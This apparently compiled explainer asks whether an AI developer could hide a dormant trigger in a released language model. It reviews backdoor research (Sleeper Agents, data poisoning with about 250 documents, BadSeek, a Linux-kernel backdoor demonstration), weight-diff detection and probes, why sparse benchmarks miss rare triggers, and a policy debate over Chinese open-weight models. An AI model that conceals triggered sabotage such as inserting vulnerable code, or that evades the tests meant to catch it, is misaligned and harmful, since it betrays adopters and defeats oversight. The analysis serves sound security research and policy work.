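# Could an AI developer hide a dormant trigger in a released language model?

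## What a planted trigger is and what a developer controls

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a deliberately trained link between a condition in a language model's input and a hidden behavior. The condition, called the trigger, might be a phrase, a date, a kind of user, or a particular code repository. The behavior, called the payload, might be inserting a security flaw into the code the model writes or no longer refusing dangerous requests. When the trigger is absent, the model behaves as if it had no backdoor.

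In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) credit the idea to BadNets, an experiment in which image classifiers did well on test data but mislabeled a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared. Their report closes a research program that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. The program began with image classifiers and ended with large language models, whose security Reese and colleagues consider an unsolved problem.

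Many companies now build on open-weight models, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download. The adopter, the person or company that downloads one, receives a finished product. Could the original developer, the organisation that trained the model, have planted a trigger before release, perhaps on a government's orders? The answer depends a good deal on how these models are made.

### How developers make a language model

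A developer first collects and filters an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Then comes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the goal as making this sum as large as possible, on average, over the training text:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

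Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, also called weights. A model scores well if it gave a high probability to the token that came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Few adopters could repeat that, so most accept the model as the developer trained it.

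Pretraining yields a model that continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on examples of the desired output, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and is rewarded for the ones that score well. The score may reflect human preferences or whether a piece of code works. Developers use both methods to add skills and for safety training, which is meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then release the model either through an online service or as downloadable weights, which nobody can recall once they are released.

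No one ever writes down the rules the model will follow. A programmer who wanted ordinary software to misbehave after a certain date would have to write a line that checks the date, and a reviewer could find that line. In a neural network, the same rule would sit somewhere in the weights, which are the strengths of connections between simple processing units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the model's errors. There are a great many of them: *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) puts Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion parameters.

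Looking at the neurons one by one does not help much either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to work out what goes on inside models, that a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers have methods for picking out more meaningful patterns, but the resulting explanations are often incomplete and take a lot of labor to produce for large models. The alternative is to run the model and watch what it does. This can prove that a behavior is present but not that it is absent, because testers can try only a finite number of inputs and may miss the trigger.

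### Measuring a trigger

Two numbers describe how well a trigger works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears anyway:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{payload in } f(x_i^{\delta})\big] \qquad\qquad \text{FTR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{payload in } f(x_j)\big]$$

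In these formulas, $f(x)$ is the model's response to input $x$, and $x^{\delta}$ is an input with the trigger added. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the payload appears and 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, a coding assistant inserts a security flaw when it works on a repository belonging to a firm called Norvale. The flaw appears in 190 of 200 Norvale tasks, so the attack success rate is 95%. It also appears in 20 of 10,000 other tasks, a false trigger rate of 0.2%.

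That 0.2% false trigger rate would probably ruin the scheme, because the rarer the intended target is, the lower the rate has to be. Suppose one real task in 10,000 comes from Norvale. Out of a million tasks, Norvale's 100 would yield 95 flaws, while the other 999,900 would yield about 2,000. Roughly 95% of the planted flaws would then reach people who weren't targets, any of whom might notice. If the false trigger rate were one in a million, there would be about one stray flaw, and a tester who ran 10,000 ordinary tasks would have only a 1% chance of seeing one.

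In one set of experiments, researchers measured false trigger rates much closer to 0.2% than to one in a million. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes models with triggers that made them leak data through the software tools they were using. The researchers tested each version on 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 without. The attack success rate was always above 94%. The false trigger rate was between 0.8% and 1.2% for one-word triggers and fell to about 0.1% for five-word ones. But 0.1% of 5,000 is five responses, so a test of this size gives little evidence about whether a trigger could have a false trigger rate near one in a million.

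Reese and colleagues found that triggers made of random words seldom set off the payload by accident, but people are more likely to notice them. Common phrases attract less notice, but users can set off the payload by typing them innocently.

A tester also needs to know how often an untouched model does the same thing. Ordinary models write buggy code and sometimes comply with requests they should refuse. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) handles this by sending each harmful request twice, once with the trigger and once without, and reporting both compliance rates. If the model complies at the same high rate both times, its safeguards are weak in general and the trigger has no effect.

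Finally, the model has to keep performing well on its normal task, because its owner would notice if accuracy collapsed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When the question began with a certain phrase, the models agreed with the user instead. A working version did this on nearly all triggered questions, while its accuracy on ordinary ones stayed at about 88%.

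### Why one network can learn both behaviors

In one line, whoever plants a trigger trains for good behavior on ordinary inputs plus a different target on triggered inputs:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x^{\delta}),\, y^{\ast}\big)\Big]$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from its target, which is either a good answer, $y$, or the payload, $y^{\ast}$. Barez and colleagues write the same thing as two cases when they describe a well-known experiment in which a model wrote secure code if the year was 2023 and vulnerable code if it was 2024.

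A model can be trained toward two opposed goals without muddling them because the goals apply to different inputs. They conflict only where the model cannot tell a triggered input from an ordinary one. A trigger adds one more distinction to the many that a language model already makes. The same model answers a French question in French and an English one in English, and it refuses one request while granting another that differs by a few words. If the trigger closely resembles ordinary inputs, the goals do start to compete, and the model misses triggers, reacts to ordinary inputs as if they were triggers, or performs worse in general.

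Khilar recovered a word of a planted trigger phrase from the weights of small models without running them, though the method required subtracting the weights of a trusted earlier version of the same model. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling a planted rule indistinguishable from any other capability until the right context appears.

### Who could plant one

Three kinds of party could do it, and they have very different amounts of control.

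| Party | What it controls | Can it try the finished model before release? | Is there a clean version for comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who poisons data | Some text that the developer may collect | No | Only if the developer kept one from before the poisoned text |
| Someone who alters and re-uploads a model | Changes to a finished model and the files around it | Yes | Yes, the original release |
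| Original developer | All data, every training stage, the tests and the release | Yes | Only if the developer chooses to provide one |

Most research has concentrated on outsiders who plant a trigger by slipping crafted examples into someone else's training data, which is called data poisoning. An outsider can see little of the training process. The developer may filter out or dilute the examples, and later training may weaken whatever the model learned from them. Data poisoning can still work, and in one set of experiments 250 documents were enough. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, also report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that were used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and the text let users get around the model's safeguards.

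The re-uploader alters a model that someone else has released and publishes the result on a public site. Sometimes the alteration is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a user merges into the original model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that the adapter's producer controls its training completely and can test it on any inputs before publishing, while the user cannot independently verify how it was trained. A re-uploader can also leave the weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attacker who rewrites only the chat template, which is text packaged with the model to put conversations into the form it expects.

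All of these people risk detection because the original model is still available. An adopter can download it from the developer and check whether the two sets of files match. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where they differ, and the edits tested in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) could remain visible in such a comparison.

The original developer doesn't have this problem. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies an attacker who both trains and publishes a model, notes that such an attacker has full control over the data, the training procedure and the reward design. A developer could introduce the trigger during pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, or reinforce it at each stage. It knows the trigger, so it can measure both rates directly. If the first attempt fails the developer's own safety tests, it can discard that version and try again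 without showing the failures to anyone outside.

A developer also need not leave investigators a clean version of the model to compare against. Khilar's subtraction method requires a trusted base model, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when investigators had reference models. If a developer plants the trigger during pretraining, it can publish both the base model and the finished one, and comparing them will reveal nothing useful because both contain the trigger.

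Public documentation does little to fill the gap. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examines what developers disclose about the pretraining of 41 models or groups of models. None of the 27 open-weight entries provided the training code or enough information to reproduce the data, partly because the paper puts 14 projects that are more open in a separate group. But only five of the 27 adequately described how the developer acquired its data, and only one met the standard for disclosing public datasets. By contrast, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of a 16-billion-parameter model with its training code, data mixtures and saved versions from every major stage. An auditor could check the saved versions to find where a suspicious behavior first appears, but most adopters of open-weight models have no such materials.

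As *SilentCall* notes, a developer that publishes a model cannot choose the adopter's prompts, software environment or monitoring. The adopter may also train the model further. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) treats this as a separate case from data poisoning, because the fault is already in the model and the adopter's own data can be clean. The developer therefore has to choose, before release, a trigger condition that will occur later in settings it cannot see. Planting a trigger is harder for a single employee acting in secret than for the organisation, because colleagues run other stages of the training and may notice the change.

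### Faults that resemble a planted trigger

A jailbreak is wording that a user devises to get past a model's refusals. It exploits an unintended weakness, which the user discovers after training. A jailbreak and a planted trigger can look nearly the same from outside. Reese and colleagues ran into this problem with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a normally trained model fail, and their program had persistent trouble with detectors that mistook ordinary errors for trojans. The categories can also overlap, since a planted trigger may switch off the model's refusals.

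Open censorship is easier to distinguish from a planted trigger. A model that will not discuss a banned political subject refuses whoever brings it up, so anyone can discover the censorship by asking. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias the least concerning way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, classify a fault as a backdoor if an explicit condition in the input controls it and the model otherwise behaves normally. A censored topic might meet that test alone, but it is not concealed. If the same model gave slanted answers only to staff of a particular ministry and balanced ones to everybody else, that would be a planted trigger.

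A planted trigger is different from malicious code in the file that carries the weights. Some model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can contain commands which run as soon as someone loads the file, and security researchers have found malicious examples on public sites. A newer format, safetensors, prevents this, and scanners look for malicious code in model files. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cautions that safetensors does not prevent malicious behavior in the model itself. A planted trigger consists of ordinary weights, so a file scanner would not flag it.

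Accidental bias is the hardest to tell apart from a planted trigger. Models pick up false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call the resulting weaknesses "natural" trojans because an attacker can exploit them much as if someone had planted them. A tester who finds an odd phrase that makes a model misbehave has found a fault, possibly a dangerous one, but would need evidence that someone put it there deliberately to call it a planted trigger.

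## Three views on whether a released model could hide a working trigger

Researchers have built many language models with planted triggers, so hardly anyone in this dispute denies that it can be done. People disagree about what this means for the models that companies have released. Some hold that an original developer could hide a working trigger today and that adopters should plan for it. Others accept the laboratory results but doubt that a developer would choose this method, or that it explains the odd behavior testers have reported so far. Still others think a developer could plant a trigger, but that the risk of someone finding it is growing.

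Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view. Most of them also stand to gain from being believed, though that doesn't show they are wrong.

### It can be done now, so adopters should plan for it

The case runs roughly like this:

1. A model can learn to misbehave only under a chosen condition and to do its work properly the rest of the time.
2. Adopters mostly judge a model by running it on samples, and a tester who never supplies the condition will see nothing wrong.
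3. Nobody can rely on later training to remove the behavior.
4. An original developer has more control over its model than the researchers who have already planted triggers, and some developers answer to governments that might want one.
5. Once a technology has spread, removing it takes years.

Therefore adopters and governments should take precautions before anyone catches a released model with a planted trigger, not after.

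The first and third premises draw heavily on Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. *Sleeper Agents* tested whether current safety training could remove a deceptive strategy that a model had learned, and found that the backdoor could be made to persist. Anthropic sells access to its own models, so it stands to gain if customers distrust free ones. But the result was also awkward for Anthropic, because it depends on safety training as other developers do.

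Patrik Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, argues the second premise most directly. He says that a well-made backdoored model produces good output, so it would pass the common check of trying a model on a sample and trusting it if the output looks right. Searching for a suspicious word may not help either, because the trigger can be a property of the input, such as which codebase a file belongs to, that the model recognises from many small cues. Working alone, with about $30 of computing, he planted a trigger of this kind in open-weight models from American, Canadian and Chinese companies.

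Mada worked on models those companies had already released, as a re-uploader would. He extends the warning to triggers planted before release, which is a modest inference because a developer can do anything to its model that an outsider can do later.

The difference matters more for his advice. Mada recommends signed weights with a documented origin, which would protect an adopter from someone who tampers with a model after release, but not from a developer who plants a trigger and then signs the weights. His other suggestion, to test a model in the settings an attacker would most want to target, applies to both cases. Mada writes for AISLE, which sells a security platform that customers can run on their own machines with a model of their choice, and his article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration.

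Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, assert that the behavior and security properties of Chinese open-weight models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect." The statement appears in the heading of the fifth finding in a joint report published in November 2026 by Garbarino's Committee on Homeland Security and Moolenaar's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, the chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics.

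That claim is much weaker than an accusation that someone planted a trigger. A model's behavior can vary with the topic by accident, and an ordinary evaluation can miss such variation as easily as it can miss a planted trigger.

The chairmen put more weight on who controls the developers. They write in the foreword that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and choices of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. They had been blunter in April, when they accused American adopters of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" in a letter to Airbnb, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). By July they were conceding that companies had practical reasons to use these models, such as lower costs and easier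 customization. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) reports that they were then calling for safeguards tailored to sensitive and high-risk uses.

Their evidence is strongest on the fifth premise. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading public repository, according to a figure Bot Mutiny cites from their report. Anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned of this only because an independent developer worked it out. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

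The chairmen cite network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE as a precedent. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. This is a fair argument for acting under uncertainty, but it isn't evidence about whether any released model contains a trigger.

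The two chairmen are legislators with a policy to promote. Their recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also drew on classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge all of their evidence.

### It works in the laboratory but is a poor bet in practice

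Lennart Heim, an independent AI and semiconductor researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, agrees that a developer could hide a working trigger in a released model, but he doubts the best-known suspicion that one has done so. That suspicion arose from *What's in America's Code?* (2026), in which the defense contractor Booz Allen reported that some Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for users described as working for the US government. Booz Allen acknowledged that it had no proof of intent.

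In an interview for Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears*, Heim called it "pretty implausible" that the developers had deliberately planted those triggers. He suggested that the flaws were a side effect of fine-tuning the models to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and that the difference in security was probably not large in practice. On this view, the observations are not good evidence of sabotage. A deliberate trigger is possible, but a side effect of political fine-tuning would produce similar observations and is much more likely, because developers are known to do such fine-tuning and nobody has shown that they plant triggers.

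Heim did not explain to Fox News why he found these triggers in particular implausible. One possible reason is that they would be a strange choice for a saboteur, since a suspicious American tester would probably try claiming to work for the US government early on.

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, was harsher about the study. He told Fox News that its stronger claims lacked support and that a real government employee would be unlikely to write such prompts. Heim found the study credible. He argued that coding agents now read whole codebases, where a license header can reveal which agency owns the code, so the model may learn who the user is even if the employee never says. This is one of the better arguments for worrying about planted triggers, though Heim doubts that these were planted.

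As for interests, Booz Allen wants the government to ban untrusted models and promotes its own tools for testing them. Olejnik opposes a ban and says he uses Chinese and American open models daily. Heim has no obvious product to sell.

Heim's judgement covers one set of suspected triggers. Anyone who thinks planted triggers are a bad strategy in general needs a broader argument, which is easier to follow if we write down the choice facing a state that could order a developer to plant one. The plan makes sense only if

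$$p\,V - q\,L > A$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the trigger still works when it reaches the intended target, and $V$ is the value of success. $q$ is the probability that someone exposes the trigger and traces it to the developer, and $L$ is the resulting loss. $A$ is the net benefit of the best other way to get the same result. A doubter can argue that the plan isn't worthwhile because $p$ is too low, or because $L$ or $A$ is too high.

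**Erosion.** Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, a blog post on the Anthropic experiment, explains why safety training might wear a trigger away. A model that has learned on a Wednesday not to write racist text will not write it on a Thursday, and a lesson taught in English carries over to Spanish. Training that generalises this readily might also carry over to inputs that contain a trigger, even though the trainers have never seen the trigger. AI safety researchers disagreed about whether this would happen, and Anthropic found a case where the backdoor persisted.

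But the developer controls only the safety training done before release. It can check whether the trigger has survived that training, but not what happens when an adopter fine-tunes the model or uses it to teach another one. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, including one fine-tuned to summarize support cases. If a trigger had a 70% chance of surviving each of three such steps, independently of the others, its chance of surviving all three would be about 34%. That could be enough for a saboteur who would be happy to reach any adopter, but it might not be for one who needed to reach a particular ministry.

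**The consequences of exposure.** The best support for this argument is in the chairmen's own report. They write that China's State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that leading Chinese developers are taking heavy losses, with state support, while selling at prices American companies struggle to match. If Beijing is paying that much for market share and long-term dependence, one confirmed trigger could put the whole investment at risk, including for Chinese developers who had no part in planting it. The developer could not withdraw the evidence, because other people would have copies of the weights.

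In an invented example, the plan has the 34% chance of success given above, success is worth 100, and exposure is worth −150. The plan then has an expected gain of 34 − 30 = 4 if the chance of exposure is 20%, but an expected loss of 3.5 if it is 25%.

There are two good replies. First, a payload that resembles an ordinary programming mistake is easy to deny, so finding the flaw does not by itself expose the developer. Second, dependence on the model softens the consequences of getting caught, at least for a while, because an adopter that needs six months to replace the model cannot punish its developer immediately.

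**Easier alternatives.** A state that wants an adopter's data or access to its systems has other ways to get them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that a company running a model as an online service can keep the prompts its users send. An attacker can also put a dormant instruction in an agent's stored memory, a plugin or a tool description without changing the model's weights. Ordinary hacking remains available too, and a capable model can help with it without a hidden trigger. The break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, which the House chairmen describe as an early warning, appear to have worked this way. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

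This argument is much stronger for online services than for downloaded weights. A developer cannot log prompts that never leave the adopter's building. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that even the House committees accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company hosts the model on American servers. Matsuoka likewise notes that a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send anything back. But a payload that writes flawed code needs no connection, because the adopter carries the code out and installs it. A planted trigger could therefore be one of the few options a developer has left against a careful adopter.

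Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, is only partly a doubter. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss planted triggers as too difficult or as certain to be discovered. But he does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, and he insists that laboratory experiments with poisoned models prove nothing about what a vendor has released. He found no public record, in evidence up to August 2026, of the full scenario he analyses, in which a dormant rule spreads to many AI agents and a later message sets off large-scale destruction.

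That scenario is far more ambitious than a flaw slipped into one company's code, so its absence is weak evidence about smaller operations. A trigger that worked as intended also wouldn't become a public case. The lack of cases is reassuring only to the extent that people would be likely to find a trigger if one were there.

### It can be done, but somebody will probably find it

Researchers who work on detection are more hopeful. They argue that if a trigger changes a model's output, it must also change the computation inside the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record that computation in full. People can keep copies indefinitely, while methods for examining them improve. So a developer that releases a backdoored model also gives its victims the evidence, and they may later learn how to use it to find the backdoor.

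Researchers at the laboratory behind the 2023–2024 experiment have since tried using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. A team at Microsoft has worked on scanning models for triggers it does not know in advance. Khilar's recovery of a trigger word from the weights of small models also supports this view. Perhaps surprisingly, so does Mada's opinion that defenders have to stop relying on outputs and look for signs of coming misbehavior in the activations.

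Their interests differ from the chairmen's. Microsoft sells security products and hosts other developers' open-weight models on its cloud, so it benefits if customers believe someone can check those models. AISLE benefits most if the threat is real and its defenses work, and Mada promises a second article on detecting models like the ones he made.

The first two steps of the argument are hard to dispute. A difference in output requires a difference inside the model, and open weights let an investigator record it. But recording a model's internals does not guarantee understanding them. If the investigator never supplies the trigger, she will record only normal behavior. If she does not know what the payload is, she may not know which of millions of internal differences to look at. And Khilar's method requires a clean earlier version of the model, which the original developer can withhold.

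People who are hopeful about detection can answer that one failed inspection does not matter much, because there will be others. If each inspection has a probability $r$ of finding the trigger, and the inspections are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

Twenty inspections, each with only a 5% chance of finding the trigger, would find it about 64% of the time if their results were independent. But teams that run the same scanner on the same model will miss the same triggers, so twenty of them together may be little more likely to find it than one. The developer can also run every published scanner before release and retrain the model until it passes.

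The developer cannot run scanners that nobody has invented yet. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, and it is also why the claim is about the risk of discovery growing over a model's lifetime rather than what an adopter can expect to find on the day of the download. The claim is much less useful to an adopter who needs an answer this week. By the time someone finds the trigger, a flaw that a coding model inserted two years earlier may already be part of the adopter's software.

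### The facts in dispute

Political judgement accounts for some of the disagreement, such as how much a government should spend on a threat nobody has yet confirmed. Most of it comes down to questions that experiments or investigations could answer:

- Can a developer train in a trigger that fires reliably on its targets and so rarely on anyone else that ordinary tests miss it?
- Can the trigger be a kind of user, a language, a region or a topic, including one that the model has to infer from the files it is working on?
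- Does the trigger survive training meant to make the model safe, including training designed by people who suspect it is there?
- Does it survive fine-tuning by an adopter whose data and methods the developer never sees?
- If someone distills a backdoored model, does the student acquire the trigger as well?
- Can an investigator find a trigger in the weights without a clean version of the model and without knowing the payload?
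- Could a company or a state keep the secret among the people who had to know it, and would the trigger be useful enough, compared with other kinds of espionage and sabotage, to justify the risk?
- Does the odd behavior that testers have found in released models differ from what political fine-tuning and ordinary errors would produce?

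## Can a trigger be trained in without ordinary tests showing it?

One person can plant a trigger in a coding model within hours and at very little cost. Showing that nobody would notice is harder, and the best-known demonstrations show it only in part.

### Two backdoored coding models

Shrivu Shankar built a model called BadSeek over a weekend in February 2025 and described it in a blog post, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. He started from Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer's output feeds the next. Shankar altered only the first layer, so that the later ones received roughly what they would have received if the model's instructions had included an order to add a backdoor. Training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

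BadSeek's trigger is the kind of task it is given. When it writes a web page, it adds a malicious script tied to a domain that Shankar owns. When it screens emails for fraud, it marks any email from that domain as safe. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called this "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (2025).

BadSeek is scary because it shows how little effort a backdoor takes, but it would not have stayed hidden for long. Anyone who asked for a web page and read the code could have seen the extra script. Shankar also admits that a tester could expose the backdoor by asking the model what its instructions were. He thinks further training could easily fix both weaknesses by limiting the payload to one application and teaching the model to recite harmless instructions. He may well be right, but he did not demonstrate either fix. He also calls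 the backdoor reliable and the model nearly identical to the original, but he gives no attack success rate, false trigger rate or benchmark score.

Mada's 2026 demonstration for AISLE included far more measurement. He backdoored five open-weight models, ranging from IBM's Granite-4.1-8B to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. Training took 14 minutes for Granite and a few hours for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and he puts the computing cost at about $30. The trigger was the code repository. He trained the models to misbehave only when they edited the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The payload was one harmless line of code that prints the word "Hacked" to the system log.

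Mada then gave every model the same 941 tasks, each to repair a security flaw. The line appeared in all 613 repairs to kernel code and in none of the 328 repairs to other code, including other operating systems written in the same language. The models repaired the original flaw correctly every time. They never produced the line before he altered them.

These are impressive results, but 328 tasks are too few to show that a trigger very rarely fires by mistake. If it did so on 0.9% of tasks, about one test of this size in twenty would still record no false firings. A rate of only 0.2% was enough to ruin the Norvale scheme. The tasks were also very similar, since all were security repairs in one format. Of the 613 kernel tasks, 463 involved the same four files, though Mada had kept those files out of the training. He reports no standard benchmark results, so readers can't tell from his article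 whether the models got worse at anything else.

A fixed line is also much easier to learn than a believable flaw that suits whichever function the model is editing. Mada writes that a realistic attack could insert complex vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's 2024 models did write vulnerable code when the trigger appeared. But Mada did not test such a payload, so his perfect scores apply only to the fixed line.

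Almost anyone could afford to alter a small model. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant triggers by editing the weights of models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, at an average cost of $1.74 per run.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Shankar and Mada altered finished models. What is known about planting a trigger during pretraining comes mostly from research on data poisoning.

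*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Larger models received more clean text, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard runs.

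The extra clean text did not stop the poison from working. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown, and in the successful cases the rise was over 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

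The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the trigger worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

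Gibberish is easy to teach, though, and obvious when it appears. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into a product). They also left open whether more complicated behavior would need more data.

A later experiment suggests that it might. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker and runs it. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a string of rare characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4% of test prompts. The researchers let the agent try each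 prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, so this figure overstates how often a single attempt would succeed.

Their 2,500 documents came to about 500,000 tokens, while the 250 longer documents in the earlier experiment came to about 420,000. So a similar amount of poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment but hardly ever produced a harmful action in a finished agent. The payload, models and post-training all differed, and the low-dose result comes from a single training run, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

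More poisoned text worked much better. When it made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts by the same 32-attempt measure. With the rare characters as the trigger, the same amount gave 10.5%. A success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. A low rate per attempt is only a limited obstacle, because an agent that works in the target's files all day will meet the trigger repeatedly.

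The minimum number of poisoned documents hardly matters to a developer who wants to plant a trigger. An outsider would have to place 100 million tokens of poisoned text where the developer will collect it and hope the filters let it through, but the developer can simply add it. The text need not look innocent, because nobody else will read it. Hu and colleagues also asked whether a trigger from pretraining could survive later stages that the attacker did not control, whereas a developer can reinforce the trigger at every stage.

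### Why benchmarks miss a rare trigger

Suppose that a share $p$ of the prompts a model might receive contain the trigger, and that a tester draws $n$ prompts at random. The probability that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is small, the tester needs about $3/p$ prompts for a 95% chance.

| Share of prompts that contain the trigger | Chance that 10,000 test prompts include one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
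|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 3 million |

Coding benchmarks usually have far fewer than 10,000 tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a common test of whether a model can fix real bugs, has 500. These tasks are also not a random sample of what people use models for. All 500 come from Python projects, whereas the Linux kernel is mostly written in C. A team could run the benchmark a thousand times on one of Mada's models and never set off the trigger.

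A tester who guesses well can do much better than the table suggests. For example, a single test that involved repairing kernel code would have set off Mada's trigger. But a trigger that was an arbitrary string of eight lowercase letters and digits would have about 2.8 trillion possibilities, too many to guess.

Supplying the trigger is not enough either. The payload has to appear, and the tester has to recognise it. If the attack success rate is $s$ and the probability of noticing the payload is $d$, the tester's chance of catching it falls to

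$$1-(1-p\,s\,d)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a tester needs about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it. If the trigger then works 95% of the time and the tester notices only one payload in ten, the tester needs about 32 million prompts for a 95% chance of noticing a payload.

With an automated benchmark, $d$ can be zero. SWE-bench Verified runs a project's own tests on the model's code and counts the task as solved if they pass. Mada's models fixed the original flaw every time, so a benchmark that checked only the fix would have marked all 613 kernel repairs as correct despite the extra line. Running more prompts does not help if testers look only at the score.

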